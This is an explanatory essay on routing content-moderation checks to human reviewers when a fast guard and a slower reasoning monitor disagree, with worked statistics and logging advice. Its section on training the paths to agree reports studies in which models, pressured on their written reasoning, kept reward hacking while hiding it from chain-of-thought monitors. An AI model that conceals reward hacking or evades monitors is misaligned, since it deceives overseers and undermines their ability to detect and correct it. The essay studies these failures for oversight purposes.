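### Where the idea comes from

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced the method in *Query by Committee* (1992). Several models, the committee, learn from the same labelled examples but end up with slightly different rules. They then vote on unlabelled examples, and a person labels the ones that split the vote. Each label proves some members wrong and so narrows down the possible rules. In the simple problems that Seung and colleagues analysed, the error fell exponentially with the number of labels, much faster than with randomly chosen examples. But if every member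 makes the same mistake on an example, the vote doesn't split and the person isn't asked to label it.

Later work used disagreement to measure uncertainty. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2017), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell trained the same network several times from different random starting points and averaged the results. The uncertainty of such an average has two parts:

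uncertainty of the average = average uncertainty of the members + disagreement between them

Suppose one guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. The average is 0.5, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, the maximum for two labels. Each guard's own uncertainty is only 0.47 bits, so the other 0.53 bits come from disagreement. If both guards had given 0.5, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero. An operator who compares only the labels will catch the first case but may miss the second, which the fast score of 0.5 would reveal.

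A third line of work, learning to defer, trains a model to decide which cases to hand to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that the decision should also depend on how reliable the person is. In its simplest form, the rule is to send a case to a reviewer if:

P(verdict wrong) × cost of an error > cost of a review + P(reviewer wrong) × cost of an error

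*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies this approach to content moderation. It trains a second model to use features of a language model's output to estimate whether the verdict is wrong, then weighs the cost of a mistake against the cost of a review. In a real moderation workflow, this method chose cases for escalation better than existing uncertainty measures did. Disagreement between a fast and a slow verdict could be another input to such a model.

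### A review queue for a million checks

In the earlier example, the fast path is right 92 per cent of the time, the slow path is right 93 per cent of the time, and the two disagree 5 per cent of the time. Suppose both paths judge 1,000,000 messages and every disagreement goes into a queue for a person to review.

| Outcome | Messages | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Both paths right | 900,000 | no |
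| Only the slow path right | 30,000 | yes |
| Only the fast path right | 20,000 | yes |
| Both paths wrong | 50,000 | no |

The fast path makes 80,000 errors, and 30,000 of them are in the queue. A queued message therefore has a 60 per cent chance of being a fast error, 7.5 times the 8 per cent chance for an average message. If the operator picked 50,000 messages at random instead, reviewers would find only about 4,000 fast errors.

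At a minute per message, reviewers would take about 830 hours to read the queue. If they made no mistakes, they would reduce the number of errors to 50,000, whichever path governed before the review. Letting the slow path govern without reviewers would reduce it only to 70,000. Under the deferral rule, if the fast verdict would otherwise stand and the reviewer is always right, a queued message is worth reviewing once an error costs more than 1.7 times as much as a review. For an average message, an error would have to cost more than 12.5 times as much as a review.

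The queue is less selective when the fast mode makes more errors. In the 2,000 run-time cases described earlier, the fast mode of *SingGuard* made 561 errors. If its two modes disagreed on 10 per cent of the cases, the queue would contain 122 of those errors, and a queued case would be only 2.2 times as likely as an average case to be a fast-mode error.

### Other uses of the same signal

An operator can also use disagreements to choose examples for retraining the guard, but a person should label them first. If the operator used the slow verdicts as labels in the example above, 20,000 of the 50,000 examples would be labeled wrong.

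Finding unclear policy wording requires comparing disagreement rates across topics, because a single disagreement is little evidence about the rule. Suppose the two paths disagree on 4 per cent of a shop's messages overall but on 30 per cent of the questions about home-made weedkiller. Someone reads a dozen of those disagreements and finds that the ban on pesticides doesn't specify whether vinegar counts. Labelling the messages one by one would leave the rule unclear. The operator can rewrite it, run both paths again on the same messages and see whether the disagreement goes away.

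A change in the disagreement rate can also be a sign of drift, which is a change in the traffic or the guard. With 100,000 checks a day and a steady rate of 5 per cent, chance typically moves the daily figure by only about 0.07 percentage points, so a rise to 5.3 per cent almost certainly has a cause. That cause might be new slang, a coordinated attack, a model update or a changed threshold. For a rule that comes up 200 times a day, chance moves the figure by about 1.5 points, and the operator would need weeks of data to notice the same rise. A steady rate is less informative, because new slang that both paths miss produces no disagreement.

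### What developers do with conflicting labels

Guard developers already use disagreement, mostly to clean or enrich their training data. The most visible result is the "controversial" label in Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which falls between "safe" and "unsafe". Operators can treat it as unsafe under a strict policy or safe under a loose one.

The Qwen Team had few naturally controversial examples, so it created the label from conflicts between models. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the team split its training data into two halves. On each half it trained one model that leaned towards "unsafe" and another that leaned towards "safe", by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Both models then labelled the other half, which they had not seen in training. Where they agreed, the example got that label, and where they conflicted, it became controversial. A larger model,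 Qwen3-32B, later helped to correct errors in the labels. (The description of the proportions is inconsistent. It first notes that extra safe examples made a model more permissive, then gives extra safe examples to the strict model. One of these is presumably a slip.)

This lets a single guard's first verdict indicate a disagreement between two models without extra computation. The scores suggest that the label picks out real differences between policies. On ToxicChat prompts, the eight-billion-parameter guard had an F1 of 82.8 when controversial counted as safe and 68.9 when it counted as unsafe. On the Aegis dataset, counting it as unsafe did better, with 91.4 against 76.0. The team's average of 90.0 over seven sets of English prompts uses the better setting for each set. With one setting throughout, the average would be 86.2 or 86.3, so the operator has to know which policy applies to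 get the full benefit. The method also shares the committee's weakness, because two models that differ only in how lenient they are will disagree on borderline cases but agree on a disguised request that neither understands.

To find difficult examples, Sreedhar and colleagues at NVIDIA had a trained reasoning guard judge each training prompt four times. The guard was right all four times on 85 per cent of the prompts. They treated the prompts it got right two or three times as close to its decision boundary, added extra copies of these to the training data and retrained the guard. Its score on the safety benchmarks rose by only about 0.5 per cent, and its score on custom policies did not improve (0.875, compared with 0.878 before). When they used reinforcement learning on the difficult examples instead, the overall score fell.

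This procedure measures variation between runs of the slow path, and it needs reference labels, which live traffic does not have. It also leaves out prompts that the guard got right once or never. That makes sense if the aim is to avoid training on wrong labels, since a consistent "mistake" may be a labeling error. But it also leaves out the guard's own most consistent errors.

SingGuard's developers mostly kept examples on which models agreed. They had a model check existing labels against their own policy, and set aside as hard cases the examples that were ambiguous or whose label might flip between safe and unsafe. Several large models then labelled the hard cases, and the developers kept an example only if each model was consistent with itself and with the others. They discarded examples with inconsistent safe or unsafe labels, and sent back for more work those where only the risk category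 was inconsistent. YuFeng-XGuard's developers dropped the inconsistent tenth of their data mentioned earlier. *YuFeng-XGuard* also describes translating a public dataset into other languages and dropping examples whose labels no longer matched.

I think discarding conflicting examples is the more questionable choice for a guard meant to warn people about hard cases. It makes the training data cleaner, but borderline messages still appear in live traffic, and the guard has trained on fewer of them. An operator could at least keep the discarded examples as a test set and check whether the guard's confidence drops on them.

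### Does disagreement find the cases that need a person?

Using disagreements to choose which messages people review relies on strong assumptions about which errors the two paths share. A good test would take a random sample of live messages, have people label all of them, and compare three review queues of equal size: the disagreements, the messages with the least certain fast scores, and a random selection. The comparison with fast scores is essential because the fast path already produces them, while finding every disagreement requires running the slow path on every message. No published study seems to have run this test on a fast guard and a reasoning monitor. The closest studies from 2026 address parts of the problem.

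*Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) had several AI agents moderate content and explain their decisions. It focused on cases where the agents gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts. For example, two agents might both write that a comment mocks a religious custom, but one allows it as satire and the other removes it. Human annotators also tended to disagree about such content. On the sample tested, choosing cases for review by the type of disagreement worked better than using the agents' verdicts alone or the amount of disagreement. So an explanation may help to identify contested cases even if it doesn't faithfully describe how the agent reached its verdict.

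A guard does not necessarily misjudge the content that people disagree about. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) separated the two problems using 142,658 online comments, each with a known share of human raters who had flagged it. It compared a model's ordinary confidence with a "decomposition-spread" signal, which breaks the judgement into parts and measures how much the results vary. For one inexpensive model, the spread was better at finding comments that divided the raters, but ordinary confidence was better at reducing the cost of moderation decisions. Human disagreement and the risk of a costly decision were almost unrelated.

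Half the raters might flag a sarcastic remark about a politician, and a service could defend either decision. All of them might flag a threat that the guard narrowly passes, which would be a serious mistake. The first kind of case helps an operator find vague rules, and the second helps it reduce errors. Nobody yet knows which kind a disagreement between a guard's fast and slow paths mainly finds. The answer may depend on the guard, since the spread signal did not help with a specialist toxicity classifier whose own confidence already tracked human disagreement.

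*Confidently Wrong* (2026) used a probe to rank a model's answers to financial questions for human review. The probe helped most with confident answers, for which the model's output probabilities were of little use. This is encouraging because a review queue based on the fast score misses confident mistakes. The study covered numerical answers from three models with eight or nine billion parameters, so its results may not carry over to moderation.

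*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports a more discouraging result. Researchers inserted errors into the material that five models were reasoning about. A probe distinguished states with an error from states without one almost perfectly (AUC above 0.98), but it did not predict whether the error would reach the final answer. If a probe flags a problem and the written reasoning shows no sign of one, the model may have registered something wrong in its input, but the operator can't conclude that the verdict is wrong.

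### Errors that both paths make

The most serious objection to a disagreement queue is that it misses errors that both paths make. In the example, it misses 50,000 of the fast path's 80,000 errors. If the two paths had the same accuracy but made their errors independently, nearly all of the fast path's errors would reach a reviewer.

| | Errors partly shared | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in the queue | 50,000 | 138,800 |
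| Fast errors in the queue | 30,000 | 74,400 |
| Chance that a queued message is a fast error | 60% | 54% |
| Fast errors that nobody sees | 50,000 | 5,600 |

An operator who judged the queue by the share of its messages that turned out to be errors would prefer the first arrangement, even though it misses almost nine times as many errors.

The usual reply is to make the second path more different from the first. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) compared a small Qwen3Guard model with three other guards on the same 467 answers to harmful requests, and each of the three disagreed with it on between 9 and 15 per cent of them. The study's overall result hardly changed with the choice of guard, so a developer who looked only at totals would not have noticed these disagreements. More disagreement is useful only if enough of it comes from errors,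 and this comparison doesn't show which guard was right.

Using a different method may help more than using a different model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) combined probes, as low-compute first filters, with language-model monitors, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites evidence that probes are a stronger defence than language models against attacks written in cipher. If a monitor can't read the cipher but a probe reacts to the main model's understanding of it, the two would disagree because the probe has information the monitor lacks. They will still share some errors, particularly when both were trained on the same labels.

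To estimate how many errors remain, the operator has to read some messages on which the paths agree. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 of the 950,000 agreed messages would be likely to contain about 53 errors, which suggests that between 37,000 and 63,000 remain. The audit finds very few of them, but it shows whether the queue is catching most errors or only a fraction.

### Messages that the slow path never reads

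A cascade produces even less information, because the two paths can disagree only when the slow one runs. If the slow path reviews only what the fast path flags, every recorded disagreement is a possible false alarm. Harmful messages that the fast path let through do not appear in the log.

Random audits of passed messages can catch some misses, but these are rare. In the earlier example of 100,000 messages, the fast path passed 94,150, of which 100 were harmful. A random sample of 1,000 passed messages would contain about one harmful message, with a 35 per cent chance of containing none. Finding none would be weak reassurance, because it is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, or some 280 harmful messages.

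The operator can find more misses for the same amount of human reading by sending the random sample through the slow path first. If the slow path checks 20,000 passed messages, about 21 of them will be harmful. With the recall of 85 per cent and the false-positive rate of 2 per cent assumed earlier, and independent errors, it would flag about 18 of these and about 400 harmless ones. A person would then read about 418 messages to find 18 misses, instead of 1,000 to find one. Someone should still read a small random share of the messages that the slow path also passed, because the two paths share some errors.

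The operator can sample some messages more heavily than others, for example by taking one in ten of the passed messages with scores close to the threshold and one in a thousand of the rest. Each miss in the first group then counts as ten, and each miss in the second as a thousand. This finds more misses for the same effort. But the second group shouldn't be dropped, because a guard that wasn't trained on a new rule will pass violations of it with high confidence. Since a single miss in that group changes the estimate by a thousand, the estimate stays rough until the sample is large.

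### Reviewers and fluent explanations

A reviewer who opens a disagreement sees unequal support for the two verdicts: a label and a number from the fast path, and a paragraph of argument from the slow path. A reviewer who always sided with the paragraph would be right on 30,000 messages in the example queue and wrong on 20,000. The operator could get the same result by always using the slow path's verdict, without paying for 830 hours of reading.

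Automated reviewers face the same difficulty. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research suggesting that AI monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

Withholding the whole explanation would deprive the reviewer of useful information. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, reports that language models can be inconsistent in their final verdicts but are good at finding the problematic parts of a text and the relevant policy clauses. That suggests showing the reviewer the message with those passages marked and the rule beside it, but neither verdict. After recording a label, the reviewer can see the explanation and revise the label. This takes longer, but it also records how often explanations change reviewers' minds.

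The operator can check whether those changes are improvements by planting messages with known labels in the queue and attaching wrong explanations to some of them. If reviewers give up correct labels after reading wrong explanations, the explanations are doing harm. The planted messages also remind reviewers that the slow path can be wrong, which is easy to forget after a few hundred good explanations.

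### Training the paths to agree

A developer who sees many disagreements may be tempted to train them away, for instance by rewarding the slow path when it ends up with the fast path's verdict. If the disagreement rate falls to zero, the queue will be empty whether the slow path has learned to copy the fast one or both paths have learned the right answer to the 50,000 disputed messages. In the first case, both paths make the same 80,000 errors that the fast path made before. In the second, 50,000 errors remain.

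*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for that model, describes a case in which training weakened a warning sign, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task properly, was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning. Yet features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in the solutions, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

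If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46. Someone monitoring only the wording would have thought hacking was declining.

Other evidence supports this. OpenAI's 2025 study *CoT Monitoring* found that adding a monitor of the reasoning to the training reward improved agents under light pressure, but under heavy pressure they learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating. Developers can also apply such pressure by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this happened in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that it was at least the second such incident at Anthropic.

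The comparison with guards holds only in part. Gemini was doing tasks in which a shortcut could earn a reward, so cheating without mentioning it could pay off in training. A guard earns no reward for passing a harmful message. If developers reward it for agreement between its verdict and its explanation, it will probably learn to copy one from the other, which needs no concealment. A guard's developers also have reference labels, so they can check whether errors fell along with disagreements, while shortcuts that a model does not mention are much harder to count. In both cases, though, it is dangerous to use a warning sign as a training target, because a fall in the sign then no longer shows that the underlying problem has become smaller.

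Keeping the explanations out of the reward may not be enough to protect them. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on small artificial tasks, found that when training penalised models whose final output admitted a form of cheating, the models stopped mentioning it in their reasoning too. A guard's fast and slow paths usually share the same weights, so training one can unintentionally change the other.

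Developers should still correct known errors. They can train on disagreements after a person has decided the right label, and reward the correct answer instead of agreement, as SingGuard's reinforcement learning does. They should also keep a random sample of human-labelled messages out of training. If disagreements become rarer and accuracy on that sample improves, the training has worked. If disagreements become rarer but accuracy doesn't improve, the slow path has probably started to copy the fast verdict.

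### What to log

Most of these checks are possible only if the operator has kept the right records. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's reasoning step by step and returns a safety flag, the type of error, its location, a confidence score and an explanation. This is a good record of one path, but studying disagreement requires the same record for both paths, plus the settings and the human reviewer's decision. The table shows an invented entry for a customer who asks a shop's chatbot for weedkiller the day after the shop bans pesticides.

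| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Fast verdict and score | safe; "unsafe" 0.31 | comparing labels and trying other thresholds |
| Fast threshold | 0.5 | separating threshold disagreements from changes of judgement |
| Slow verdict, rule and score | unsafe; pesticides; 0.97 | comparing labels and reasons |
| Policy version | shop rules, version 14 | finding unclear or recently changed rules |
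| Model and prompt versions | guard 2.1; prompt 7 | telling drift in the traffic from an update |
| Slow path saw the first verdict | yes | judging how much an agreement is worth |
| Reason for the slow check | random audit, 1 in 50 | estimating totals from a sample |
| Verdict that took effect | safe | tracing complaints |
| Reviewer's label before the explanation | unsafe | measuring the pull of the explanation |
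| Final human label | unsafe; pesticides | counting errors and retraining |

The policy version should point to the exact wording each path received, since some apparent disagreements come from one path still using last week's rules. If the slow path saw the first verdict, anchoring makes its agreement weaker evidence, though its disagreement may be stronger evidence. The sampling rate is easy to forget and can't be reconstructed later, but without it an analyst can't tell whether ten misses in the log represent ten in the traffic or five hundred.

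A missing slow verdict needs its own value in the log. If the software records a timeout as "unsafe" because the service fails closed, each timeout on a message the fast path passed will look like a disagreement. A server problem could then fill the review queue with harmless messages.

The final human label is one person's decision and can be wrong. *The Gray Area* (2026) studied disagreements among moderators on Reddit and scored language models separately on disputed and undisputed cases. An operator can find similar disagreements by giving a share of the queue to a second reviewer who doesn't see the first reviewer's label. If the two reviewers agree with each other but not with the guard, the guard probably needs retraining. If they keep disagreeing about messages under the same rule, the rule is more likely to be the problem, and the log should keep both labels.
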